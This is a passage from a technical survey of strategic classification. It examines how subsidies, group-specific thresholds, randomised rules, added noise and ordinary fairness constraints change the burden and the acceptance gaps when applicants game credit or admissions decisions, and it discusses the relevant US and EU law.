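The two models differ in who pays, who is eligible, whether the subsidised change makes people better qualified, and whether the decision maker can respond by changing its rule. Only the last difference protects B, because when the rule is fixed, lower costs can't hurt the people who receive the subsidy, even if they use it only to manipulate.

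A third model supports this reading. *Screening with Disadvantaged Agents* (Beyhaghi, Camara and colleagues, 2023) models a school that wants to admit highly skilled students but sees only test scores, which depend on skill multiplied by effort. Disadvantaged students can put in less effort, for example because of jobs or childcare. A third party gives every student the same extra time to spend on study or leisure. As in the model of recourse, the subsidy is universal and places no burden on the decision maker. But the school can change its admission rule in response.

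Beyhaghi and colleagues prove that the school never does worse with the subsidy, and that a large enough subsidy lets it tell high-skill from low-skill students perfectly. For the proof, they construct a new rule that gives high-skill students at least the same chance of admission as before and low-skill students at most the same chance. Even high-skill students can be worse off under this rule, because they may have to put in more effort. The school might choose a different rule, so this doesn't prove that the subsidy would harm students. But it suggests that the risk of harm remains even when a third party pays and everyone is eligible.

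Whether the change is a real improvement affects how willing the decision maker is to keep its rule fixed. At a threshold of 0.625, a half subsidy for manipulation lets in members of B who start between 0.375 and 0.5 and remain unqualified. If they had really improved to 0.625 instead, they would all be qualified, and the decision maker would have no new errors to guard against.

In *Incentivizing Recourse Through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, Estornell and colleagues (2023) find that a decision maker that can audit people for misreported features would spend a considerable part of its auditing budget on subsidies for recourse (real improvement), even if it cares only about its own utility. But subsidies for real improvement can have side effects. In simulations in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019), large subsidies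 for one group lowered the share of qualified people in others.

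## Can the decision rule itself equalise the burden?

A decision maker that can treat the groups differently can give group B a lower threshold, which is cheaper than a subsidy. In the running example, this can remove every error and cut B's burden without making A worse off. But requiring the two burdens to be exactly equal can leave B worse off than the most accurate thresholds would.

### A separate threshold for each group

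Suppose group A's threshold stays at 0.75, where its social burden is 0.25 and its welfare is 0.375. The decision maker could then choose group B's threshold with any of three aims.

| Aim | B's threshold | B gets in from | Burden on B | B's welfare | Qualified B members rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.4375 | none |
| Same burden as A | 0.677 | 0.552 | 0.25 | 0.386 | 5.2% of B |
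| One rule for all | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 12.5% of B |

Lowering B's threshold from 0.75 to 0.625 helps every member of B who starts between 0.5 and 0.75 and leaves nobody in A worse off. The decision maker also gains, because it no longer makes any errors.

At a threshold of 0.625, B's burden is half of A's. B's burden at a threshold σ is 8(σ − 0.5)², so the decision maker would have to raise the threshold to 0.677 to make the burdens equal. That would hurt B and add errors without helping A.

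The decision maker could instead leave B's threshold at 0.625 and lower A's to 0.677, which gives both groups a burden of 0.125. But it would then wrongly accept 7.3% of A, or 3.7% of all applicants, whereas raising B's threshold misclassifies 2.6% of all applicants. A decision maker that minimises errors subject to equal burdens will therefore raise B's threshold, which hurts B. Requiring only that B's burden be no higher than A's avoids this, since the most accurate thresholds already meet that requirement.

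B does better here because its members can't move far, so the decision maker can sort them with a lower threshold. Braverman and Garg also argue in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* that high manipulation costs help a group that has its own rule, even though they hurt it under a shared one.

Group A may still object. If the shared threshold started at 0.625, raising A's to 0.75 cuts A's welfare from 0.5 to 0.375 and changes nothing for B.

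Separate thresholds can also miss their target if the decision maker calculates them from data that don't reflect how people respond. In one experiment in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), a firm that did this accepted more of the qualified Black applicants than it would have without a fairness constraint, but fewer of the qualified applicants in the other three groups.

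### Should people know their group's threshold?

A decision maker might want to keep separate thresholds secret to limit gaming or avoid controversy. Suppose the thresholds in the running example are 0.75 for A and 0.625 for B, but everyone believes that a single threshold of 0.7 applies. Members of A then stop at 0.7, and the rule rejects everyone in A who started below 0.75, including half of its qualified members. In B, qualified people who start below 0.575 don't try, although they could have reached 0.625. Others in B raise their scores more than they need to.

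Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Partial Fairness Awareness* that secrecy raises manipulation costs for both groups. In their model, people first aim for the wrong threshold and then correct their mistake. With the running example's linear costs, however, a member of A who gets a second attempt incurs no more total cost than someone who knew the threshold from the start, so the extra cost falls only on B.

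They also claim that secrecy always reduces the number of qualified people accepted. But their proof includes a loss in B that need not occur, because members of B who aim higher than necessary still get in.

One proposed compromise is to publish a list of fairness constraints that might be in force without revealing which one is. People guess which constraint applies and update their guess after each decision they receive. In simulations on four datasets, this produced smaller gaps in acceptance rates than full disclosure, and the system accepted more qualified people than under secrecy.

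However, the gap widened as people learned, from 0.170 after five rounds with the slowest learning that Lv and colleagues tested to 0.196 after 40 rounds with the fastest. Their measure of qualified people accepted rose from 0.545 to 0.597 between the same two settings. They also prove that people eventually work out which constraint applies, so the method only delays disclosure. Few people apply for a loan 40 times, though, so many applicants would never work it out.

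### Why equal acceptance rates don't equalise burdens

Keswani and Celis asked whether ordinary fairness constraints, such as equal acceptance rates, also reduce differences in burden. They measure acceptance rates on people's original features. If each point of score costs a group the same amount, its burden is

burden_g = k_g · r_g · d_g,

where k_g is the cost per unit of score, r_g is the share of the group that starts below the threshold, and d_g is how far below it those people are on average. The averages can cover the whole group or only its qualified members.

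Equal acceptance rates make r_A and r_B equal but don't affect the other two factors. In the running example, both groups have the same original scores, so equal acceptance rates require equal thresholds. With both thresholds at 0.75, half of each group's qualified members start below the threshold, and those members fall short by 0.125 on average. The burden is 4 × 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.25 for A and 8 × 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.5 for B.

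Even with equal costs, the burdens can differ if the rejected members of one group are further from the threshold.

Costs per unit may also vary along the scale. If they always lie between m_g and M_g for group g, the social gap satisfies

gap ≤ M_B r_B d_B − m_A r_A d_A.

To see the link with acceptance rates, let h be B's acceptance rate minus A's. Then r_A = r_B + h, and the bound becomes

gap ≤ r_B (M_B d_B − m_A d_A) − m_A d_A h.

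Accepting more of B relative to A raises h and lowers the bound. But when h is zero, the first term remains and can be large.

### Using the bound to train a classifier

Keswani and Celis turn this into a training method in which the decision maker looks for the most accurate classifier that keeps the right-hand side at or below a chosen limit. A limit of zero ensures that B's burden is no higher than A's. Keswani and Celis suggest that a negative limit may be appropriate where a group has been disadvantaged in the past.

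The decision maker can get r_g and d_g from the data but has to estimate the range of costs, perhaps from how rejected people have behaved before. The method also works with several features if the classifier compares a weighted sum of them with a threshold. k_g is then the lowest cost of raising that sum by one point.

The bound is exact when costs are linear, but can be almost useless when they aren't. If the cost is the square of the distance moved, for example, the cost per unit is close to zero for people just below the threshold, so m_A = 0. The bound can then guarantee a gap of zero only if nobody in B starts below the threshold. A decision maker who knows the cost function would do better to calculate the burdens directly.

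They tested the method on three kinds of data:

- **Artificial data.** Each group had 500 members, and B's scores were twice as spread out as A's. One classifier had to keep the groups' acceptance rates within 40 percentage points of each other, while another had to limit the burden gap. As the scores became more spread out, the burden gap grew under the first constraint and stayed close to zero under the second. A limit of 40 points is very loose, so this is weak evidence about equal acceptance rates, although the formula covers that case.
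- **Credit scores.** They tried every pair of whole-number thresholds from 1 to 100 for Black and white borrowers. Among pairs with nearly equal acceptance rates, the burden gap ranged from −12 to 30 points of score. The most accurate pair that met the burden constraint had an accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.88 without it. (The constraint printed in the paper has the wrong sign on the acceptance-rate term, so anyone who wants to use it should derive it again.)
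- **Income data.** The task was to predict which of about 251,000 Californians earned more than $50,000. People could change their occupation, hours and class of employer, and each change cost Black people twice as much as white people.

The income results show how far the two goals can be from each other.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Black acceptance rate minus white | Burden gap |
|---|---|---|---|
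| No constraint | 0.84 | −0.11 | 2.23 |
| Equal acceptance rates | not compared here | 0.01 | 1.12 |
| Burden constraint | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Equal acceptance rates halved the burden gap. To close it completely, the classifier had to make the acceptance rate for Black people 24 percentage points higher than the rate for white people.

Keswani and Celis call the loss of accuracy minimal, but Black people made up only 7% of the data. If the whole loss fell on them, predictions about them would be nearly 30 percentage points less accurate.

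The training method also measures errors on people's original features. In the running example, a decision maker that ignored people's responses would set both thresholds at 0.5 and find that the constraint added no errors, although the rule would wrongly accept a quarter of A. The reported losses may therefore be a poor guide to what a lender would lose in practice.

The costs in these tests were also assumed. The credit-score test used the same costs for both groups, so it covers only differences in their original scores.

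### Minimising the error of the worst-off group

A decision maker that can't use separate thresholds can still choose a shared rule with both groups in mind. Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024), in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, propose choosing the rule f that minimises

max{error_A(f), error_B(f)},

where the error rates apply after people have responded. If several rules come close to the minimum, the decision maker can pick the one with the lowest overall error.

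In the running example, a shared threshold σ between 0.625 and 0.75 misclassifies a share 0.75 − σ of A and σ − 0.625 of B. Setting σ to 0.6875 minimises the larger share, making both 6.25%. The overall error rate is the same throughout this range, so the decision maker loses no accuracy by choosing this threshold.

But the errors still favour A, because the minimax measure weights wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections equally. If the threshold was 0.75 before, lowering it to 0.6875 helps both groups. If it was 0.625, raising it to 0.6875 makes both groups worse off to correct errors that benefited A. A measure that counted only wrongful rejections would give a threshold of 0.625 instead. Diana and colleagues leave measures for particular types of error to future work.

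They give two ways to find a minimax rule. The simpler one extends Hardt and colleagues' method for separable costs. For each group's cost scale, it takes one candidate threshold per person in the sample. It then tries every combination of thresholds, one from each scale, as a rule that accepts only applicants who pass them all.

This is practical only when there are few groups. With 1,000 people in the sample, there are about a million combinations for two groups and a trillion for four. It also assumes that the same accepted features have the lowest cost to reach for every group, which is true when one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's.

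The other method works for more general costs by reweighting the groups repeatedly:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Find the rule with the lowest weighted error.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η·error), where η sets the size of the adjustment, and rescale the weights to sum to 1. Groups with more errors gain weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then pick one of the resulting rules at random.

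Getting within 0.05 of the lowest possible worst-group error for two groups takes about 2,200 rounds. The decision maker has to announce which rule it picked before people respond. Otherwise people would respond to the whole set of possible rules, and the average error would no longer equal the average of the rules' separate errors. The proof requires the two to be equal.

Diana and colleagues tested a version of this method on data about crime, reoffending, credit and heart failure. They compared it with a classifier that ignored manipulation and one that raised its threshold by the average amount people could manipulate. When all groups could manipulate equally, the raised-threshold classifier did nearly as well as the new method on most datasets. When smaller groups could manipulate more than larger ones, the raised-threshold classifier's worst-group error was up to 2.17 times that of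 the new method on the heart data, 1.42 times on credit and 1.17 times on reoffending.

The researchers chose how much each group could manipulate, and some groups were very small. The smallest in the credit data had 50 members, so a 30% test set would include only about 15 of them.

### Making acceptance a matter of chance

People manipulate their scores because a small increase can turn a certain rejection into a certain acceptance. A rule under which the chance of acceptance rises gradually can remove that incentive. If f(x) is the chance of acceptance at score x, nobody gains by moving as long as

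f(y) − f(x) ≤ c(x, y) for every x and y.

Braverman and Garg judge rules by their accuracy minus the manipulation costs that qualified people incur. They prove that, for a single score and under mild conditions on costs, some rule that gives nobody a reason to manipulate does at least as well as any other.

Under an arbitrary rule, each person's gain is their chance of acceptance after responding minus their cost. The proof constructs a new rule that accepts each person with that probability at their original score, so nobody needs to change it. Unqualified people are accepted no more often than before, and qualified people save in costs whatever they lose in acceptance. The theorem can fail if costs are weighted less than errors.

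Applying this to a fixed threshold of 0.625 and group A's costs gives a rule under which the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.375 to 1 at 0.625. The chance rises by 4 per unit of score, which equals A's cost per unit, so members of A don't gain by raising their scores. B's cost is 8 per unit, so members of B don't raise theirs either. The table compares this gradual rule with other shared rules, including one discussed below that draws a threshold at random and announces it.

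| Shared rule | Errors in A | Errors in B | Welfare (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.625 | 12.5% | none | 0.5, 0.4375 |
| Fixed at 0.6875 (minimax) | 6.25% | 6.25% | 0.4375, 0.375 |
| Fixed at 0.75 | none | 12.5% | 0.375, 0.3125 |
| Gradual, from 0.375 to 0.625 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Drawn between 0.5625 and 0.8125, then announced | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.4375, 0.375 |

The gradual rule is very good for group B. It treats the groups identically without using group membership and makes no more errors overall than the best fixed threshold, and nobody wastes money on manipulation. However, it rejects 6.25% of the qualified people in each group by chance.

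The randomised rule is hard to keep to, because once nobody manipulates, the decision maker can see everyone's true score and could eliminate its errors by switching to a fixed threshold of 0.5. If applicants expect the switch, they will start manipulating again. Braverman and Garg prove that any randomised rule more accurate than the best fixed rule creates this temptation, so such a rule works only if the decision maker can commit to it.

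Having several decision makers causes another problem. Suppose two colleges use the gradual rule independently and a student needs only one place. If the chance of an offer from each college is p, the chance of at least one offer is 1 − (1 − p)². Near the bottom of the range, this chance rises twice as fast as p, at a rate of 8 per unit of score. Manipulation is then worthwhile for members of A but not B.

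### Adding noise to the scores

Braverman and Garg suggest giving the decision maker less precise information instead. Suppose an exam board adds a random error of up to 0.125 in either direction before reporting each score, with every value in that range equally likely. A fixed threshold of 0.5 on the reported scores then gives applicants the same chances as the gradual rule. This threshold is also the decision maker's best choice given the reported scores, so the decision maker has no reason to abandon it later.

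A similar result holds for scores that follow a bell curve. With enough noise to stop the low-cost group from manipulating, the decision maker's best threshold is equally accurate for both groups. In some cases the noise also increases overall accuracy, because it prevents more errors than it causes.

This depends on applicants getting only one draw. If students can retake the exam and submit their best score, they are in the same position as students applying to two colleges. Someone also has to stop the decision maker from obtaining the exact scores elsewhere.

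### Treating similar people similarly

Zuo and Khalili use randomness for a different purpose. As well as similar costs, they want two people with similar features to have similar chances of acceptance:

|P₁ − P₂| ≤ M · (distance between their features),

where P₁ and P₂ are the two people's chances and M is a fixed limit. As with costs, a fixed threshold breaks this requirement under common conditions, however large M is.

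Their solution is to draw the threshold at random and announce it before people respond. They cap the probability density at L, so two people in the same group whose scores differ by d can differ in their chance of acceptance by at most L·d. They find the most accurate distribution by dividing the range of possible thresholds into small bins and choosing a probability for each, which is a standard linear programming problem.

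This timing removes most of the benefit of randomness for B, because people see the threshold before they respond and so still manipulate. In the running example, drawing the threshold uniformly at random between 0.5625 and 0.8125 gives each group the same average welfare as fixing it at 0.6875, but causes more errors. It also treats similar people from different groups very differently, since someone who starts at 0.5 has a 75% chance of acceptance in A and a 25% chance in B. Using a separate distribution for each group can bring their acceptance rates closer together, but requires the decision maker to use group membership.

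Zuo and Khalili measure accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both false positives and false negatives and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On credit score data, the strictest cap they tried reduced the F1 score only from 0.986 to 0.975, while the largest difference in treatment per unit of distance fell from 4.42 to 0.1. On data about whether law students pass the bar exam, even the loosest cap reduced the F1 score from 0.68 to 0.587.

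We can learn little about manipulation from the credit result, because the assumed costs were so high that nobody would raise their score by more than 0.1 points. That is at most 1% of the scale, since the strictest cap is possible only if the scale is at least ten points long. In both datasets, the caps had no consistent effect on the gap between racial groups.

Under group constraints, each person still responds only to the decision rule, whereas a promise to treat similar people similarly encourages people to copy accepted peers, the behaviour that *Beyond Independent Manipulation* describes.

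### What the law allows

An important difference between these interventions is whether the decision maker uses group membership to make decisions. Separate thresholds and subsidies reserved for B require this. Minimax training uses group labels to build the rule but not to apply it, and the gradual rule requires only an estimate of the lowest costs. However, Braverman and Garg note that a legal requirement to treat applicants with identical features the same way could rule out random decisions.

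In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly prohibits employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful, which leaves little room for admissions thresholds that differ by race.

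The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. It makes an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which serve people with particular social or economic needs. Under the long-standing version of Regulation B, which implements the act, a for-profit lender needs a written plan for such a programme and must show that the people it wants to help would probably not get credit under its usual standards, or would get it on worse terms. The qualified members of B whom a threshold of 0.75 rejects fit this description well.

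In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed narrowing that exception by barring for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes. A lender planning such a programme needs to check which version of the regulation is in force.

European Union law also prohibits direct discrimination by race and sex in employment and many services, but lets member states adopt "positive action" to compensate for disadvantage. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this exception narrowly. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that favoured sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex over better-qualified ones. A lender could argue that an applicant from B with a score of 0.625 is just as qualified as one from A with 0.75, but even if true, this may not be a sufficient defence. In *Test-Achats*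 (2011), the court struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different prices based on statistical differences in risk.

Even rules that ignore group membership can be hard to design without data on who belongs to each group. Regulation B generally bars American lenders from asking about race or sex, except in mortgage lending and a few other cases. The EU's data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. However, the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, permits its use under strict conditions to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring.

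Basing help on income avoids some of these problems, because neither the American credit act nor the EU's equality directives list low income as a protected characteristic. Where costs depend mainly on income, this would also target help more precisely than group membership does, by reaching poorer members of A and excluding richer members of B.

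## What do ordinary fairness constraints do when people respond to them?

A classifier trained to satisfy demographic parity on existing data can stop satisfying it once people respond to the classifier. The gap in acceptance rates between groups can end up larger than if the decision maker had ignored fairness.

An ordinary fairness constraint has no effect in the running example, because every shared threshold already satisfies it. A threshold of 0.75 accepts 25% of each group if nobody responds, but 50% of A and 37.5% of B once people do. Ordinary fairness constraints don't account for the cost of responding, unlike the burden constraint of Keswani and Celis.

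### How a fairer classifier becomes less fair

Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*, compare an ordinary classifier, trained only for accuracy, with a constrained one, trained for a mix of accuracy and fairness. They measure unfairness as the gap between the groups' acceptance rates, whether overall, among qualified people or among unqualified people. A fairness reversal occurs when the constrained classifier has the smaller gap on the original data but an equal or larger gap after people respond. Both groups have the same costs in their model, so reversal doesn't require unequal costs.

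To see how this happens, suppose everyone has a cost of 4 per unit of score, so anyone can rise by up to 0.25, but group A starts with higher scores. The share of A that starts at σ or above is 1 − σ², and the share of B is (1 − σ)². If nobody responds, a threshold of σ produces a gap in acceptance rates of

(1 − σ²) − (1 − σ)² = 2σ(1 − σ),

which is largest at 0.5.

People are qualified at 0.6 or above, so the ordinary classifier uses a threshold of 0.6, where the gap is 48 percentage points. Suppose a constraint limits the gap to 42 points. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 meet the limit exactly, and every threshold between them exceeds it. The constrained classifier uses 0.7 because that misclassifies 10% of applicants, while 0.3 misclassifies 30%.

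| | Ordinary classifier | Constrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Acceptance rates if nobody responds (A, B) | 64%, 16% | 51%, 9% |
| Gap | 48 points | 42 points |
| People get in from, after responding | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Acceptance rates after people respond (A, B) | 87.8%, 42.3% | 79.8%, 30.3% |
| Gap | 45.5 points | 49.5 points |
| Errors after people respond | 25% | 15% |

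Everyone who starts within 0.25 of the threshold can get in by manipulating their score. The lowest successful starting score is therefore 0.45 under the constrained classifier, close to where the gap is largest, and 0.35 under the ordinary classifier, which is further away.

The constraint doesn't help group B in absolute terms either, because it lowers B's acceptance rate whether or not people respond. The decision maker gains, with errors falling from 25% to 15%. Estornell and colleagues call this an accuracy reversal and prove that it also occurs for some level of manipulation whenever the constraint raises a single threshold.

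Whether the constrained classifier ends up with the larger gap depends on how far people can move their scores. If each unit of score cost everyone 8, the constrained classifier would still have the smaller gap after people respond, but only by one point (48.9 against 49.9). With the running example's unequal costs of 4 for A and 8 for B, both gaps are much larger, and the constrained classifier again has the larger one (61.7 points against 60.2 for the ordinary classifier).

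### When to expect a reversal

A constraint can shrink the gap by accepting more people from the disadvantaged group, which Estornell and colleagues call inclusiveness, or by rejecting more people from the advantaged group, which they call selectivity. They find that, of the two, only selectivity leads to reversals. The people whom a selective classifier newly rejects tend to be just below the threshold, so they can most easily get back in.

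For a single score, they prove that if the constrained threshold is higher than the ordinary one, a reversal occurs at some manipulation budget (the most people will spend). As budgets grow, everyone can reach the ordinary threshold before everyone can reach the higher one, and the ordinary classifier has no gap once it accepts everyone. The guarantee is therefore limited, since it holds even if the only budgets that cause a reversal are so large that the ordinary classifier rejects almost nobody.

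The converse, that a reversal can happen only if the constrained classifier is more selective, holds if we also assume that, as the threshold rises, the error rate falls and then rises, and the gap rises and then falls. Estornell and colleagues prove that, with several features, selectivity is enough for a reversal under two common types of cost if the constrained classifier accepts only people the ordinary one would also accept.

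A constraint tends to make a classifier selective when the advantaged group is overrepresented just above the ordinary threshold. In the example, 60% of the people who start at 0.6 belong to A, so raising the threshold removes more of A than of B. If people were qualified at 0.4 instead, the same limit of 42 points would lower the threshold from 0.4 to 0.3. After people responded, the gap would be 9.5 points with the constraint and 25.5 without it, but the constraint would raise the error rate from 25% to 35%.

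A decision maker that knows the costs can prevent the reversal. In the example, a threshold of 0.95 would accept exactly those who start at 0.7 or above and restore the gap of 42 points. However, it would also raise the burden on qualified people, and it works only because everyone can move the same distance.

### How often it happened in experiments

Estornell and colleagues trained four kinds of ordinary classifier and three kinds of fairness-constrained classifier on data about income, community crime, law students, school pupils and credit. They describe reversals as "quite common", though not universal. Reversals were most frequent when training put moderate weight on fairness, and larger when the classifier used group membership and people could misreport it.

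Three of their examples show the two ways of meeting a constraint. The percentages are acceptance rates before anyone responds, counting a favourable prediction as acceptance.

| Data | Advantaged group, ordinary → constrained | Disadvantaged group, ordinary → constrained | Result after manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Men, 63% → 42% | Women, 45% → 39% | Reversal at some budgets |
| Community crime | White, 84% → 62% | Non-white, 26% → 23% | Reversal at some budgets |
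| Law school | White, 64% → 62% | Non-white, 35% → 51% | Constrained classifier stays fairer over a broad range of budgets |

On the income and crime data, the constraint reduced the gap but made both groups less likely to be accepted. An auditor could spot this warning sign without data on manipulation by checking whether the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate went up.

How often reversals happen also depends on the features. In *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021), an earlier version of the work, Estornell, Das and colleagues found that reversals were common on law school and crime data but infrequent on reoffending data when the classifiers used many features. They attribute this partly to the best predictors of reoffending being less closely tied to race. In all of these experiments, the researchers calculated people's responses from assumed costs, so the results show how fragile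 the classifiers are but don't measure how often reversals happen at real lenders or colleges.

### Manipulation by imitation

Estornell and colleagues study decision makers that don't anticipate manipulation. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, ask what changes when the decision maker does anticipate it. They also replace the usual model, in which manipulation adds a given number of points to a score. Their main example is a student who pays someone else to sit an exam and so has a chance at the kind of score a qualified person would get.

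The game works as follows:

1. The decision maker publishes a threshold for each group. It knows how manipulation costs are distributed in each group, but not what any individual would pay.
2. Each person learns their own cost, which doesn't depend on how much their score rises.
3. Unqualified people decide whether to imitate the qualified. Those who do receive a score drawn at random from the scores of their group's qualified members.
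4. The decision maker accepts everyone at or above their group's threshold.

Qualified people never manipulate in this model, because imitating people like themselves gains them nothing. For an unqualified person, the benefit of imitation is the increase in their chance of acceptance:

benefit(σ) = F₀(σ) − F₁(σ),

where F₀(σ) and F₁(σ) are the shares of the group's unqualified and qualified members who score below the threshold σ without manipulation. They manipulate if their cost is no higher than this benefit. The benefit is small when the threshold is very low, since unqualified people would probably get in anyway. It is also small when the threshold is very high, since even a qualified person's score would probably fall short. It peaks somewhere in between.

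### Why anticipating manipulation can widen the gap

A decision maker that anticipates imitation moves each threshold away from this peak to make imitation less worthwhile. The direction depends on what share of the group is qualified. Zhang and colleagues call a group majority-qualified if the decision maker would profit from accepting everyone in it. If accepting a qualified person gains as much as accepting an unqualified one loses, this means more than half of the group is qualified.

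The threshold for a majority-qualified group is below the peak, so the decision maker lowers it further. The threshold for a majority-unqualified group is above the peak, so the decision maker raises it. If the majority-unqualified group was already at a disadvantage, the gap between the groups widens. In the standard model, by contrast, manipulation leads the decision maker to raise the threshold.

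A numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that in both groups, a share 1 − σ² of qualified people and a share (1 − σ)² of unqualified people score σ or higher. Costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both kinds of error matter equally. The groups differ only in their share of qualified people, which is 70% in one and 30% in the other.

| | Group that is 70% qualified | Group that is 30% qualified |
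|---|---|---|
| Threshold, ignoring manipulation | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Threshold, anticipating it | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Qualified members accepted, ignoring manipulation | 91% | 51% |
| Qualified members accepted, anticipating it | 97% | 19% |
| Unqualified members who manipulate, ignoring manipulation | 42% | 42% |
| Unqualified members who manipulate, anticipating it | 30% | 18% |

Anticipation reduces manipulation in both groups, but it nearly doubles the equal opportunity gap, from 40 points to 78. This harms the qualified members of the less qualified group, although they never manipulate.

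The gap can also narrow or reverse direction. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen when most people in both groups are unqualified and the advantaged group's manipulation costs are low enough. The decision maker then raises the threshold more for the advantaged group. In the example, suppose the group that was 70% qualified is instead 40% qualified, and its costs are spread between 0 and 0.5. A decision maker that ignores manipulation accepts 64% of that group's qualified members and 51% of the other group's, while one that anticipates manipulation accepts 17% and 19%. The gap almost disappears, but only because the rule now rejects most qualified people in both groups.

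### The credit-score results

Zhang and colleagues applied the model to the Federal Reserve's credit-score data, in which 76% of white borrowers, 34% of African-American borrowers, 57% of Hispanic borrowers and 80% of Asian borrowers repay. With equal stakes, African-American borrowers were therefore the only majority-unqualified group. The table shows the equal opportunity gap (the difference in acceptance rates among people who would repay) between African-American borrowers and each other group.

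| Compared with African-American borrowers | Ignoring manipulation | Anticipating it, equal costs | Anticipating it, lower costs for African-American borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White borrowers | 0.136 | 0.355 | 0.556 |
| Hispanic borrowers | 0.034 | 0.292 | 0.493 |
| Asian borrowers | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.533 |

The gap between white and African-American borrowers more than doubles when the lender anticipates manipulation, and grows further when manipulation costs fall for African-American borrowers. In that last column, the lower costs hurt African-American borrowers because the lender sets a stricter threshold for them. Under a shared threshold, lower costs are usually an advantage.

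Zhang and colleagues had no data on the cost of manipulation, so they assumed it. In the middle column, the average cost is 0.83 for everyone, where acceptance is worth 1. In the last column, it falls to 0.63 for African-American borrowers. The results are very sensitive to this choice. When the researchers spread everyone's costs evenly between 0 and 1, the middle-column figure for white borrowers rose from 0.355 to 0.743. Milli and colleagues assumed that raising a score costs Black borrowers more than it costs white borrowers, the reverse of the last column. In Zhang and colleagues' model, that would make the gap smaller than in the middle column.

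The gaps are calculated from people's original scores. This doesn't affect equal opportunity, since qualified people don't manipulate in the model. But the corresponding gaps in overall acceptance rates (0.449, 0.611 and 0.680 for white borrowers) leave out the unqualified people who are accepted through imitation.

In one case in the experiments, anticipation instead narrows the gap. If the lender loses twice as much on a default as it earns on a good loan, the Hispanic and African-American groups both become majority-unqualified. As the researchers lowered the assumed costs of Hispanic borrowers, the gap between the two groups closed and then reversed.

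### Does a constraint encourage manipulation?

When a decision maker that anticipates manipulation must also satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity, the constraint usually raises one group's threshold and lowers the other's. A group manipulates more if its threshold moves closer to the point where imitation is most beneficial, and less if the threshold moves away from that point or crosses it and ends up far enough beyond.

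In the example where 70% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified, equal opportunity makes both groups manipulate more if they are the same size. Here it requires a shared threshold, and the best one is 0.5, where unqualified people gain most from imitating qualified ones. Half of the unqualified people in each group then manipulate, up from 30% and 18% without the constraint. But the rule also accepts 75% of qualified people in both groups, so the less qualified group still gains a great deal from the constraint.

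**One group manipulates more and the other less** if one group is large and almost entirely qualified. Suppose the large group makes up 90% of applicants and 95% of its members are qualified, while the small group is still 30% qualified. The constraint now lowers the small group's threshold from 0.90 to 0.09, well past the peak. Manipulation among unqualified people rises from 8% to 16% in the large group and falls from 18% to 16% in the small one. Zhang and colleagues prove that opposite effects can also occur when both groups are majority-qualified or both are majority-unqualified.

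A fairness constraint can make both groups manipulate less when both are majority-qualified or both are majority-unqualified, and one of them is large and close to the dividing line. The large group's threshold then moves slightly away from its peak, while the small group's threshold moves all the way across its own peak. Whether this happens also depends on how the groups' scores are distributed. Demographic parity can sometimes discourage both groups from manipulating even when only one is majority-qualified. Equal opportunity can't do so in that case if qualified members have the same score distribution in both groups and unqualified members do too.

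In the credit-score simulations, constraints generally encouraged one group to manipulate and discouraged the other. When the groups' costs were very different, the low-cost group manipulated more. When manipulation costs were very high for everyone, demographic parity encouraged both African-American and Hispanic borrowers to manipulate. For white and Asian borrowers, the two constraints sometimes had opposite effects on the same group.

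A constraint can also help a decision maker that doesn't anticipate manipulation, if it happens to move the thresholds to where people gain less from imitation. In one simulation, equal opportunity raised the lender's utility from 0.181 to 0.201 on Asian borrowers and from 0.396 to 0.397 on white borrowers. These gains are small, and they depend on manipulation causing large losses without the constraint.

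Whether fairness constraints encourage gaming therefore depends on the case. The case with equal-sized groups also shows that the number of people who manipulate is a poor measure of whether a constraint is worthwhile. The model rules out genuine effort, through which a constraint could change who becomes qualified.

### Does it help to hide the constraint?

Lv and colleagues attribute fairness reversal to telling people which constraint applies, so they want to publish only a list of possible constraints. But people in Estornell and colleagues' model respond to the classifier, whether or not they know how the decision maker trained it. If a lender publishes a threshold of 0.7, hiding the fact that demographic parity produced it won't prevent a reversal. Hiding the constraint can matter only if it also leaves people unsure of the threshold.

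In Lv and colleagues' simulations it does. Each person starts out believing that several options are equally likely, such as no constraint, demographic parity and equalised odds (equal acceptance rates among both the qualified and the unqualified). They choose the features with the best expected result, see the decision and revise their beliefs:

new belief in m ∝ old belief in m × (probability of that decision under m)^η,

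where m is one of the possible constraints and η sets how quickly people learn. Suppose someone considers two constraints equally likely and is rejected, which would happen with a probability of 0.8 under one and 0.2 under the other. If η is 1, their belief in the likelier one rises to 80%. If η is 0.1, it rises only to 53%.

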